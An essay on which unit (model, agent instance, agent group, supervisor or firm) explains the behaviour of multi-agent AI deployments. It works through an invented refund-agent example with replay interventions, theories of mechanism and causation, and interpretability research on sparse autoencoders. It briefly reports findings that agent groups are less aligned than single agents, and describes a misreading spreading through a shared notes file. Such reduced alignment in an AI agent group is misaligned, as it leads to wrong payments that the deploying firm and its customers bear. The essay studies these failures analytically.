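# Units of analysis for explaining the behaviour of multi-agent AI deployments

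## The question, the candidate units and an example

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through a tool, observe the result and repeat. A multi-agent deployment is a working system of two or more agents that affect one another, together with their tools and the people who supervise them. When a deployment does something nobody intended, an engineer or a regulator will want to know what produced it. The answer has to name a model, one running agent, the agents as a group, the group and its supervisor, or the organisation that set them all up. The unit of analysis is whichever of these the explanation names, and the explanation cites its make-up and activity as producing the behaviour.

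The choice of unit matters because a deployment may not behave as its agents do alone, and there is some evidence that it doesn't always. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against safety guidelines. It found the groups more effective but less aligned (roughly, less in keeping with what people want of the system), and attributed the difference to compartmentalisation and the agents' helpfulness towards one another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so whoever governs a deployment has to govern the whole system. That seems too strong as a general claim, and their own text qualifies it, since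 many of the failures they examine are single-agent failures that spread or grow. Because failures differ in this way, one has to work out the unit case by case.

### A week of refunds

The following example is an invention, numbers included.

A firm uses AI agents to handle refunds. A planner agent sorts the incoming requests and passes them to two worker agents, which run on the same model. A worker compares a request with the refund policy and drafts a decision. A checker agent, which runs on a different model, passes or rejects the draft, and a payment tool sends the money. The workers and the checker also read and write a shared notes file, which holds rulings on awkward cases. A human supervisor must approve refunds above $500.

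In one week the checker passes 1,000 refunds. It sends 200 of them to the supervisor, who rejects 2, both of which break policy. The tool pays the other 998. An audit later finds that 40 of the paid refunds break policy, 10 of them above $500. The audit traces the problem to one worker that had misread a rule about opened goods and written its misreading in the notes file. ("Misread" means only that the worker's text contradicted the rule.) The other worker and the checker both applied the note.

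The firm kept the week's requests, so its engineers can rerun the week with something changed. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the engineers replay each version many times and average the results.

| Change in the replay | Average wrong payments |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Notes wiped daily | 5 |
| Checker unable to read the notes | 12 |
| Notes wiped daily and checker unable to read them | 4 |
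| Another model for the workers | 36 |
| Supervisor removed | 42 |

This deployment is more complex than most firms had in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, marketplaces and financial firms, found that customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, with a router handing off to a specialist. Deliberate coordination among several agents was rare outside coding tools. But they do describe errors spreading as in the example: one agent's false output enters a shared file, another agent treats it as real, and it is eventually accepted as fact.

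### Models, harnesses, instances and links

A model is a trained network with fixed weights, and many agents can run on it at once. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, memory, tools, permissions and control loop. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the loop, tool execution and turn management, and call the memory and extra tools a "scaffold". Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, include all of these in the "harness", along with retry logic, verifiers and credential handling. The broader definition is more useful for explaining behaviour, because whether the checker may read the notes depends on permissions and whether the notes are kept overnight depends on memory, and the model's weights determine neither.

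Zhu and Cai describe the system that produces a reported result as S = (M, H, E, U): a model, a harness, the environment it operates in, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They define it this way because "model performance" often belongs to the whole configuration. They cite SWE-agent, a coding system that showed how much the design of the commands and feedback can affect results when the model is held fixed. But the formula doesn't settle where the boundary lies when several agents run together. The checker and the notes file belong to E if the boundary is drawn around one worker, but are inside the boundary if it encloses all the agents.

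An agent instance is one running copy of a model in a harness, with its own context (the text it has received and produced so far). The two workers share their weights but are separate instances, so one could misread the rule while the other only picked up the misreading. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. Reid and colleagues count structured calls between programs, messages, and reading and writing a common file as links. The notes file is therefore a link, but it is easy to miss because a diagram of which agent messages which would leave it out.

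### The candidates

For the refund week there are at least six things that an explanation could name.

- A step, meaning one action by one agent: the worker's output when it misread the rule, say, or the checker's pass on a particular request.
- A model. An explanation of this sort cites what every instance on the same weights has in common.
- An agent instance, such as the worker that wrote the note.
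- The group of agents, with the links between them. *Simulating Organized Group Behavior* (2026) makes this choice for human groups. It gives the group a decision-making logic of its own, derived from historical records, where earlier simulations let group outcomes emerge from simulated individuals.
- The group with its supervisor.
- The firm, which let the notes persist, gave the checker the same file as the workers, and set the limit at $500. Thirty of the 40 wrong payments fell at or below that limit and never reached a human.

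Most of these units sit inside the next one. The model is the exception, because the same weights may run in both workers and at many other firms.

Giving the workers a different model only brings the total from 40 to 36, but that isn't enough to strike the model off the list. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the replacement model tends to misread the rule about opened goods in the same way, the replay shows that this swap does little, but it doesn't show how much the workers' common tendency to misread matters.

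### Mechanism

Listing the agents, the file and the tool doesn't explain anything yet. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the definition of a mechanism that philosophers of science now quote most often: "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up to finishing conditions. Entities are things, activities are what those things do, and a mechanism needs both. On this view, penicillin's activity is strictly what cures the pneumonia, and the drug itself counts as a cause only in a derivative sense. Similarly, the activities in the example are the agents' writing and reading of the notes file, which does nothing just by being stored on a disk.

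They also require each stage to lead to the next without gaps. In a mechanism drawn as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can say what that activity is, the explanation is incomplete. For the refund week, the arrows run from a worker's misreading to a note, from the note to the other worker's drafts and the checker's passes, and from there to the payment tool. The explanation "The workers' model did it" includes almost none of these activities.

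Machamer and colleagues drew their account from neurobiology and molecular biology and left open whether it applies to social mechanisms, let alone to software agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have generally not tried to state necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, so the definition can't be used as a test to choose among the six candidates. The account is still useful here because it holds that a mechanism is partly defined by where it starts and finishes. A mechanism that finishes with one payment may therefore have different parts from one that finishes with a week's total of 40.

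### Cause and intervention

Many things take part in a mechanism without much affecting its outcome. Identifying the ones that do affect it requires an account of causation, and James Woodward's fits replays best. *Making Things Happen*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2003 book of that name, summarizes his view that the possibility of intervention and manipulation is essential to causation and explanation. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y.

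"In the right way" means that the change to X can affect Y only through X. Such a change is called an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention, which are easier to follow with an example. In this example, X is whether the notes last beyond a day, Y is the number of wrong payments, and the intervention is the nightly wipe.

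1. The wipe alone must settle whether the notes last. If the workers can rebuild yesterday's file from their own memory, it doesn't.
2. The wipe must not affect wrong payments by some other route. Suppose it also restarts the workers, and freshly started workers make fewer mistakes. The drop from 40 to 5 might then owe nothing to the notes.
3. Nothing that affects wrong payments by another route may trigger the wipe. Wiping only on quiet days would break this condition.
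4. The other causes of wrong payments, those off the path from the wipe through the notes, must stay as they were: the same requests, the same policy, the same supervisor.

The size of an effect is then the difference between two settings of X, given some background B. Where outcomes vary from run to run, one compares averages:

effect = E[Y | do(x), B] − E[Y | do(x′), B]

E is the expected value, and do(x) means that an intervention sets X to x, rather than X merely being observed at x. The effect can depend heavily on the background, which is easy to overlook. While the notes persist, the checker's access to them adds 40 − 12 = 28 wrong payments. With a daily wipe, it adds only 5 − 4 = 1, so neither figure is the "real" effect of the access. We also can't divide the wrong payments into a share for each cause. The wipe alone removes 35 and cutting off the checker's access alone removes 28.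 These add up to 63, more than the original 40, because both changes interrupt much the same route.

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) warns that agents in a group affect one another, and that this interference breaks the standard causal assumptions behind attribution unless the experimenter designs around it. Suppose the engineers had cut the checker off from the notes for half the requests in a single run and compared the two halves. Both halves would have shared one notes file, so the change in one half could have affected the other. Replaying the whole week each time avoids that.

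On this account, omissions can be causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because the plant would have lived if watered. Theories that require a continuous physical process from cause to effect have to deny this. Much of what one would want to say about the firm concerns omissions, such as the fact that nobody there was comparing the notes with the policy.

### Two questions about the same week

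Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow a long tradition in treating a scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question. The exact question matters. In a contrastive question, we ask why one thing happened and not some stated alternative. One example is "Why 40 and not 5?", and the answer from the replays is that the notes persisted from day to day and the workers and the checker relied on them.

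One wrong refund from the same week was $80 for a pair of opened headphones. A worker drafted an approval, the checker passed it, the sum was too small to reach the supervisor, and the tool paid. Had the checker rejected the draft, the $80 would not have been paid, so the checker's step was a cause of the payment. But reversing that step only reduces the week's wrong refunds from 40 to 39, which explains almost none of the gap between 40 and 5. Nor does that gap explain the headphones refund, because five wrong payments remain on average even when the engineers wipe the notes, and the averages don't show whether this refund would be one of them.

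How much the supervisor matters depends on the alternative it is compared with. The supervisor approved all ten wrong payments above $500 and could have stopped each one by rejecting it. Removing the supervisor would raise the total number of wrong payments by only 2, but a supervisor that caught all ten would have reduced it to 30.

Researchers who study the internals of AI systems have also found that explaining a single action or output may not explain a system's wider behaviour. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that methods aimed at a single component can explain why an agent selected an action at a given step, but not why the whole sequence failed. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give an example from a single network. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label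 reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image explains that one output. Researchers learned why CLIP relied on labels only when they studied the network systematically and found units that respond to both images and text.

Kästner and Crook also allow a component to be any structure that serves a function, whether or not the designers specified it. This is useful for deployments because the component that matters in the refund week may well be a group of two workers, a checker and a file that nobody at the firm ever defined as a unit.

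### Observing, intervening, answering for it

Three other units are easy to confuse with the unit of analysis. One is the unit of observation, a term from social science. In the textbook chapter *Unit of analysis and unit of observation*, DeCarlo (2018) defines the unit of analysis as the entity a researcher wants to say something about, and the unit of observation as the item the researcher actually records. The research question determines the unit of analysis, while the unit of observation depends largely on how the data are collected. Someone who studies how colleges deal with students' addiction to gadgets might read policy documents, but the findings would still be about colleges. The unit of analysis can also be a group, as in an example from *The Practice of Social Research*, where a survey of the percentage of households with an internet connection is about households. In the refund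 week, the firm's logs record messages and tool calls, but the answer to "why 40 and not 5?" is about a group.

DeCarlo describes two mistakes that follow from confusing the two. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about a small unit from data on a larger one. In the example, 40 of 998 payments were wrong, or about 4%, but this doesn't mean that each worker goes wrong 4% of the time, because one worker could account for nearly all the errors. Reductionism is the reverse mistake, drawing conclusions about a large unit from data on a smaller one. DeCarlo's example is the claim that Rosa Parks started the American civil rights movement by keeping her seat on a bus, when her part was important but one among many. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the transcript in which the worker misreads the rule, because the misreading is vivid and comes first. Yet a daily wipe would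 have kept the week's total down to 5 on average without anyone correcting the worker.

The unit of intervention is whatever somebody changes to get a different result. The group may explain the 40 even if the easiest remedy is to change a setting on one file. The remedy's success is evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't make the file the whole explanation.

The unit of responsibility is whoever has to answer for the outcome. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party answerable for each agent, and they observe that dismissal and liability do not work on the agents themselves. A group of agents can therefore produce the 40 wrong payments while the firm owes its auditors the explanation. The firm would be answerable for all 40 even if the right explanation involved only a single worker. Reid and colleagues blur this distinction slightly by defining attribution as assigning "causal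 responsibility" for an outcome to the agents and to their principals, the humans or organisations on whose authority the agents act. Methods of attributing failures can, at best, establish the causal part.

### Two tests for a boundary

A precise question narrows the candidates but doesn't reduce them to one. For "why 40 and not 5?", there is a strong case for including the workers, the checker and the notes file in the unit, and a weak case for including the supervisor. No replay tested the planner, so whether it belongs is unknown. Two tests help decide what to include. A candidate has causal unity to the degree that its parts depend on one another more than on what lies outside it, which is close to what theorists of complex systems call near-decomposability. It has well-defined inputs and outputs if everything that passes between it and the rest of the world goes through its interface,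 a limited set of channels that an investigator could list.

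## Whether there is one right unit

Both tests for a boundary would be easier to apply if a deployment came already divided into units that investigators only had to find. Realists about units think that complex systems do have such divisions, which exist no matter who is studying the system, and that a good explanation follows them. Pluralists think that most systems can be divided correctly in several ways, and that the purpose of an inquiry decides which one to use. The dispute is well developed in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. The evidence there concerns single networks, so how much of it applies to a group of agents is a separate question.

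### The search for a network's true features

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the realist aim as finding how best to carve a network "at its joints". The obvious units have worked poorly. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the components that let a language model relate one word to another. Whole layers seem too coarse. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, usually across many neurons, that each correspond to some property of the input, such as a mention of cats.

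Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list, or dictionary:

a ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Here a is the activity at one place in the network, written as a list of numbers, and b is a constant. Each d is the direction for one candidate feature, and its h is how strongly that feature is present. Training favours sums that are accurate but use few features, so for any one text nearly all the h's are zero. The researcher sets m, the size of the dictionary, before training.

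*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). A realist would hope to find such a set.

Feature splitting is an obstacle to that hope. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into features for the letters in base64, the digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. The method gives no reason to call either dictionary the right one.

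Experiments by Leask and colleagues, mostly on the small language model GPT-2, counted against completeness and atomicity. When they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Even very large dictionaries miss a lot. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a test in which researchers put the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, which then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Leask and colleagues also ran a second autoencoder on the features, which split many of them into parts. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

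A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily divide a network's representations into finer units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, which makes six features. A large dictionary may instead have nine entries, one for each combination, because using one entry for "blue square" is sparser than using two for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

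Realists can reply that splitting is a fault of the method. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes splitting to a mismatch between some features, which take up several dimensions, and standard autoencoders, which give each entry only one direction. If the autoencoder is limited to using fewer directions at once than the feature has dimensions, it has to split the feature to reconstruct it accurately.

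In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) suppose that a network represents every text exactly as a sum of at most K features from a list of M, and that the features occur in rich enough combinations. They prove, under some further technical conditions, that any other exact list needs at least K features for some texts, and that any list shorter than M needs at least 2K for some texts. If networks work this way, larger dictionaries should keep many of the features found in smaller ones, and broad features that disappear through splitting should reappear as dictionaries grow further.

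The test covered dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary, and dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their features. The match for one broad feature, the prefix "a", got worse as dictionaries grew and then recovered. It no longer got worse when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per text as the largest, which suggests that the feature had split because the limit on features per text was too tight.

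This is evidence for the realist, though it comes from only two models, both of which turn text into vectors rather than write replies. The theorem is also conditional, and Peng and colleagues admit that its conclusion is so strong that one might doubt the premise instead. A pluralist could even accept the theorem, because it singles out one list as the most economical, and that standard comes from the investigator.

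A dictionary is also hard to check because, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, nobody has the true list of features to compare it with. The paper proposes testing whether separate training runs produce matching dictionaries. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for having found the true features. The test also requires a definition of agreement. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare entries by their directions, by the texts on which they are active and by their effects on the output. They prove that these comparisons can give completely different results: two entries may share a direction and never be active together, or always be active together and have unrelated directions.

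### The pluralist argument

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that researchers treat feature splitting as a problem because they assume there is one true decomposition still to find. They object to phrases such as "ground truth" features for the same reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mechanisms are nested, so the parts of one mechanism are often mechanisms themselves.
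2. No level is privileged. Lower-level mechanisms are not more real or more important than higher-level ones.
3. Which level matters most depends largely on what the investigators are trying to do.
4. Thus, we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and not by how closely it mirrors a unique "real" structure.

The first premise is fairly uncontroversial. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, but someone else can ask how firing works, and the answer involves ion channels opening and closing. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, adds that practical considerations and the interests of the people who want the explanation determine where this nesting stops.

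Support for the second premise comes mainly from the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one of these as the true level. That doesn't prove the same is true of networks, but the premise doesn't require networks to lack atoms. Even if Peng and colleagues have found some, it wouldn't follow that every explanation should cite them. Yao (2021) argues similarly in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that we can explain how a program works without describing how electrons move in the processor.

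On this view, the dictionary with one base64 feature and the dictionary with three can both be right. The broad feature may be enough to stop a model from writing base64, but explaining how the model predicts the next character may require the narrow ones.

However, the premises support less than they seem to. Nesting shows that one can describe a system correctly at several levels, but not that there are several correct ways to divide it at one level. "Blue square" overlaps with both "blue" and "square", so it isn't part of "blue" in the way that an ion channel is part of a neuron. The network in that example represents colour and shape separately, so the realist seems right to prefer the six features to the nine. The pluralist can reach the same conclusion from step 4, because with the six features, one change to "blue" affects blue things of every shape.

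### From a network to a deployment

Much of this also applies to multi-agent deployments. Most of the candidate units are nested there too, but the model cuts across them, much as "blue square" cuts across colour and shape. Agent instances may also fail as units for explaining behaviour, as neurons did, since both are parts that engineers built in.

The limits of passive data also apply to multi-agent deployments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Similarly, if the firm's checker always ran straight after a worker, engineers couldn't tell from the logs alone how much each contributed. They would have to change one and keep the other fixed.

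People make a difference, however. Engineers can restart a network from the same state as often as they like, but a supervisor who has learned of ten mistaken approvals will remember them, so a faithful replay probably needs recorded decisions or a stand-in. People also read explanations. A report that blames hasty approvals may make the supervisor stricter, and the report then describes a system that no longer exists. (An agent's behaviour could change too, if someone put the report in its context.)

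They also take the inquiry outside the machine's own records. Yao compares explaining AI with investigating an air crash, where reading the flight recorder is only the first step because the causes often involve pilots, maintenance crews and operating procedures. Similarly, a trace of the refund agents' messages wouldn't show why the firm set the approval limit at $500.

The other difference is that parts of a deployment can change during a run. A trained network normally keeps its weights while it works, but the firm could restart a worker on Wednesday, move it to another model on Thursday and replace the supervisor by Friday. Whether this is still the same group depends on the question. If we are explaining the week's total, the group could survive the replacement of every member, as long as something does the workers' job and reads the notes. But if we are asking which instance first misread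 the rule, Thursday's replacement can't be the answer. This resembles Suvorikova and colleagues' finding that whether features are the same depends on what one compares, and it gives pluralism somewhat more support for deployments than for networks.

### The vendor who blames the user

If the right unit depends on the explainer's goals, people with bad goals can presumably choose it too. Suppose a vendor sold the firm its refund agents. When the auditors complain, the vendor replies that a human approved every wrong refund above $500, so the explanation is a careless supervisor. This suits the vendor, but it isn't simply false, because the supervisor could have stopped all ten of those payments. A realist can answer that the vendor has chosen the wrong unit, but a pluralist seems unable to say this.

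A pluralist who rejects an investigator's choice of unit has a better reply than objecting to the investigator's goals. Those goals determine the question, but once the question is fixed, facts about what depends on what rule out some units. According to Yao, the relevant causes are those that make a difference to the contrast being explained.

For example, the supervisor can't be the unit that explains why there were 40 wrong payments and not 5, because even a perfect supervisor would have left 30. The workers, the checker and the notes file remain candidates, because the daily wipe does close the gap.

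Another question is why the supervisor stopped only 2 of the 12 wrong refunds that came up for approval, rather than all 12. This question takes the 12 drafts as given. The supervisor doesn't read the notes file, and wiping it can't alter drafts that have already arrived, so the file can't explain the approvals. The answer has to involve the supervisor and whatever affected the approvals, such as the information in the drafts or the 200 requests to get through that week. The vendor is right about where to look, but hasn't shown that the supervisor was careless.

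A vendor can still choose a convenient question as well as a convenient unit, and pluralism has no rule against it. But once the vendor states the question, anyone can see that it covers only 10 of the 40 wrong payments, and auditors who asked about all 40 still don't have an answer.

The facts sometimes support more than one unit. To explain the 40 payments, one could name the group that spread the error, if the question is how it spread, or the firm that let the notes persist, if the question is why the arrangement allowed it. Adding the firm's payroll office would explain nothing more, since none of the payments depends on it.

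A realist may say that this concedes that joints exist, at least relative to a question. I think that is largely right, but it leaves open whether one division serves every question. In the refund week it doesn't, because the supervisor is central to one answer and plays no part in the other. Still, a group that appeared in the answers to many questions would have a better claim to be a joint, much like the features that persist from one dictionary to the next.

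### Explanations for different changes

People usually want an explanation so they can change something, and Yao sorts explanations by the kind of change they support. Each of his four types concerns either a particular output or a general pattern, and either the mechanism or its social setting. He wrote about single models, but the types fit the refund week well enough.

| Type | Question about the refund week | What the firm might change |
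|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Which steps led to the headphones refund? | The note about opened goods |
| Expectation | What errors does this arrangement tend to produce? | How long notes last and which agents read them |
| Explication | How can the supervisor understand why the checker passed a draft? | What the approval screen shows |
| Role | Should agents pay refunds of up to $500 without human approval? | The limit, or the supervisor's duties |

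None of these replaces the others. Showing that the firm had authorised the agents to pay small refunds wouldn't show that they had applied the policy correctly. Yao treats an explanation's truth and its power to help people understand as separate requirements, so a useful explanation must still be accurate. If the approval screen showed a clear reason unrelated to why the checker passed a draft, the supervisor would feel better informed but be less able to catch the error.

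Kästner and Crook agree that what is relevant in a system depends partly on someone's interests. But they argue that even a large collection of explanations tailored to particular contexts, like the explanation of CLIP's single output, won't predict what the system does in new situations. The firm could diagnose all 40 wrong refunds one at a time, correct the note about opened goods, and still be unprepared when a worker misreads a different rule and writes the misreading in the file.

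## Causal unity: when parts hang together as one thing

To judge a candidate's causal unity, an investigator has to work out which parts belong to it and how tightly those parts are connected to one another, compared with their connections to anything outside. Parts can belong to a candidate without being tightly connected. For example, everyone who buys a lottery ticket on a given day contributes to that day's sales, so each buyer belongs to whatever explains the sales figure, but the buyers needn't affect one another at all.

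### Which parts belong

Something can be inside a system without being a working part of it. *The requirements of mechanistic explanation* gives the example of a car, whose engine and gas tank help to explain how it accelerates, while its mud-flaps and windshield wipers don't. The refund firm's message log probably isn't a working part of its system either, assuming none of the agents reads it.

Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and its working parts constitutive relevance. The best-known test for it is mutual manipulability, from Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Suppose that a whole, S, does something (ψ), and that something inside it, X, does something else (φ). X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing if:

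1. X is part of S;
2. some intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
3. some intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Neuroscientists damage or stimulate a part of the brain and watch the animal, and they also set the animal a task and record from the part. Doing both helps to exclude things that merely accompany the behaviour. For example, blood flow in the brain rises during a mental task, but Craver points out that preventing the rise wouldn't prevent the task. Similarly, the message log grows as refunds go through, but deleting it wouldn't change the payments.

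In the refund week, ψ stands for turning the week's requests into payments, 40 of which were wrong. The notes file meets the second condition because wiping it every night reduces the wrong payments from 40 to 5. To test the third condition, the engineers could replay a week in which nobody returns opened goods. If the note about opened goods never appears, changing what the group does has changed what the file contains.

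The payment tool also passes. Switching it off would stop every wrong payment, and a busier week makes it send more money. But the tool pays whatever reaches it, and it would work the same way in a week with only 5 wrong payments. So it is part of the mechanism that pays refunds, but how it works doesn't help explain why there were 40 wrong payments and not 5. Some parts of a mechanism aren't worth mentioning in answer to a particular question.

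### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The third condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, discuss the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when something touches them. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Touching the plant looks like an intervention on the whole. But the touch doesn't change the folding first and the cells afterwards, because what happens in the cells is what the folding consists of. The argument, slightly simplified, is:

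1. A whole's behaviour can't change unless the behaviour of some part changes.
2. Wholes and their parts don't cause one another's behaviour.
3. So anything that changes the whole's behaviour must also change some part by a separate causal path.
4. An intervention on the whole, made to test its effect on a part, may reach that part only through the whole.
5. Thus nobody can carry out the intervention that the third condition requires.

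If a component must pass the test to be a part, no mechanism has any parts. Treating the test as only sufficient avoids this conclusion, but then the test never identifies a part. The same difficulty arises with the refund agents. The engineers cannot change the wrong payments while leaving the agents alone, and the replay without opened goods directly changes what the workers do.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that nobody intervened on a whole in these experiments. They treat ψ as a process with an input and an output, and count whatever lies "causally between" the two as a part, so the whole doesn't have to act on its own parts. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when an experimenter touches its head. The touch is an intervention on the input, and a sensory neuron belongs to the mechanism if the touch makes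 it fire and its firing helps to produce the retreat.

Their revised test combines three experiments with a matching condition. For the notes file, it would go as follows:

- Supply the usual requests but block the file, and see whether the wrong payments change. The nightly wipe is a partial version of this.
- Write the misreading into the file by hand, and see whether wrong payments follow.
- Supply the usual requests, leave everything else alone, and see whether the misreading appears in the file during runs that end in wrong payments.
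- Check that the notes in these experiments are of the same kind.

The fourth item matters because an unusual intervention can have effects that the part never has in normal operation. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster but can't kill it, whereas overstimulating the neuron can. Similarly, a planted note reading "approve everything" would no doubt cause wrong payments, but that wouldn't show that ordinary notes cause them.

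Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test turns being a part into a kind of causation. This matters to anyone who, like Craver (2007), wants constitutive explanation to be distinct from causal explanation, but it seems to matter little to engineers who want to know what carried an error from the requests to the payments.

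Another of their objections, which matters more in practice, is that the experiments can all succeed even if no influence ever runs the whole way from input to output through the part. Suppose the firm wipes the file every night. On busy days, the workers write notes containing a misreading, but the checker has no time to read them, and wrong payments go through because everyone is hurrying. On quiet days, the workers write nothing, but a manager posts a note containing the same misreading, and the checker follows it. Blocking the file on a quiet day reduces wrong payments, and planting a note on a quiet day adds some. Watching on a busy day shows the misreading appearing in the file while wrong payments go out. The notes also match, but no request ever leads to a wrong payment through a note.

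As a remedy, Baumgartner and Casini suggest holding the background steady, blocking the other routes, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. Replaying the same week holds the background steady, but the engineers would still have to block the other routes.

### Leaving things out

Choosing a unit also means excluding things. The revised test can show that something is a part, but it can't rule anything out, because a part can fail the test. Craver and colleagues accept this and describe two kinds of part that their test tends to miss.

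One kind of part is a stable structure that the process relies on but doesn't change. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. The bicycle won't go without the bracket, but pedalling doesn't alter it, and nobody can make the bicycle move by acting on it. The permission that lets the checker read the notes is similar. Withdrawing it reduces the number of wrong payments to 12, but incoming requests don't change the permission. Baumgartner and Casini deny that such structures lie between input and output, which seems right, and would treat them as outside conditions that alter the input's effect. Either way, the explanation should mention the permission, because it affects how many wrong payments are made.

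Removing a part may also have little visible effect if the part has a backup. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other usually takes over, and a test of how well the body regulates its fluids may show no change. Similarly, if one refund worker stopped and the other took on its requests, the week's total might barely change, even though both workers normally do the work. The engineers would have to stop both to find out whether the total depends on them.

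Baumgartner and Gebharter offer a different way to check a list of parts. If every attempt to change the whole also changes something on the list, the best explanation is that the listed parts constitute the whole. If the whole and its supposed parts were merely correlated because the same causes affected both, someone would probably find a way to change the whole without changing the parts. Later work calls a version of this idea the No De-Coupling account. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, summarise it as the view that constitution best explains why nobody can break the coupling.

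The list "workers, checker, notes file" leaves out something that makes up the week's total of wrong payments, because a perfect supervisor would reduce the total without changing what anything on the list does. Adding the payment tool fixes this, because every payment goes through it. The fix is somewhat weak, since any list that includes the tool would pass, so the engineers still need to test each part separately. Baumgartner and Gebharter also admit that the evidence can only be inductive, because someone may yet find a way to change the outcome without changing the listed parts.

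A workable rule for deployments is to leave a component out of the unit if changing it makes no difference to the outcome under the relevant background conditions, and the engineers have ruled out a backup that could hide its effect. The message log can be left out under this rule, but the planner can't be yet, because nobody has tried changing it.

### How tightly the parts hold together

Systems differ in how strongly their parts affect one another. According to Ylikoski, in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms*, cell biologists and neuroscientists study highly integrated systems, while evolutionary biologists and social scientists study more dispersed ones. He adds that social wholes usually contain people, ideas and artefacts, and that the relations among these parts matter as well as which parts are present. Multi-agent deployments also mix different kinds of parts, and they could fall almost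 anywhere between integrated and dispersed.

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of the middle ground in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperature starts out uneven, it soon evens out within each room but takes much longer to even out between rooms. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, but over a long period the rooms affect one another through something like their average temperatures only, so one can ignore the individual cubicles.

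The refund agents can serve as a small example. Let the rule they are reading be the number of days a customer has to return opened goods. At each step, every agent replaces its reading with a weighted average of all four agents' readings. The two workers and the checker each put a weight of 0.33 on each of the three of them, themselves included, and 0.01 on the planner. The planner puts 0.97 on itself and 0.01 on each of the others. If w₁ and w₂ are the workers' readings, c the checker's and p the planner's, the readings after one step are:

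w₁′ = w₂′ = c′ = 0.33w₁ + 0.33w₂ + 0.33c + 0.01p

p′ = 0.01w₁ + 0.01w₂ + 0.01c + 0.97p

The workers and the checker use the same weights, so they agree after a single step. To follow their gap from the planner, let m be the average of their three readings. Then:

m′ = 0.99m + 0.01p

p′ = 0.03m + 0.97p

m′ − p′ = 0.96(m − p)

The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.96 at each step, and since 0.96¹⁷ is about 0.5, it halves in about 17 steps. Here are the readings if one worker starts at 30 days, the other worker and the checker at 15, and the planner at 10:

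| Step | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Checker | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 10.3 |
| 17 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.4 |

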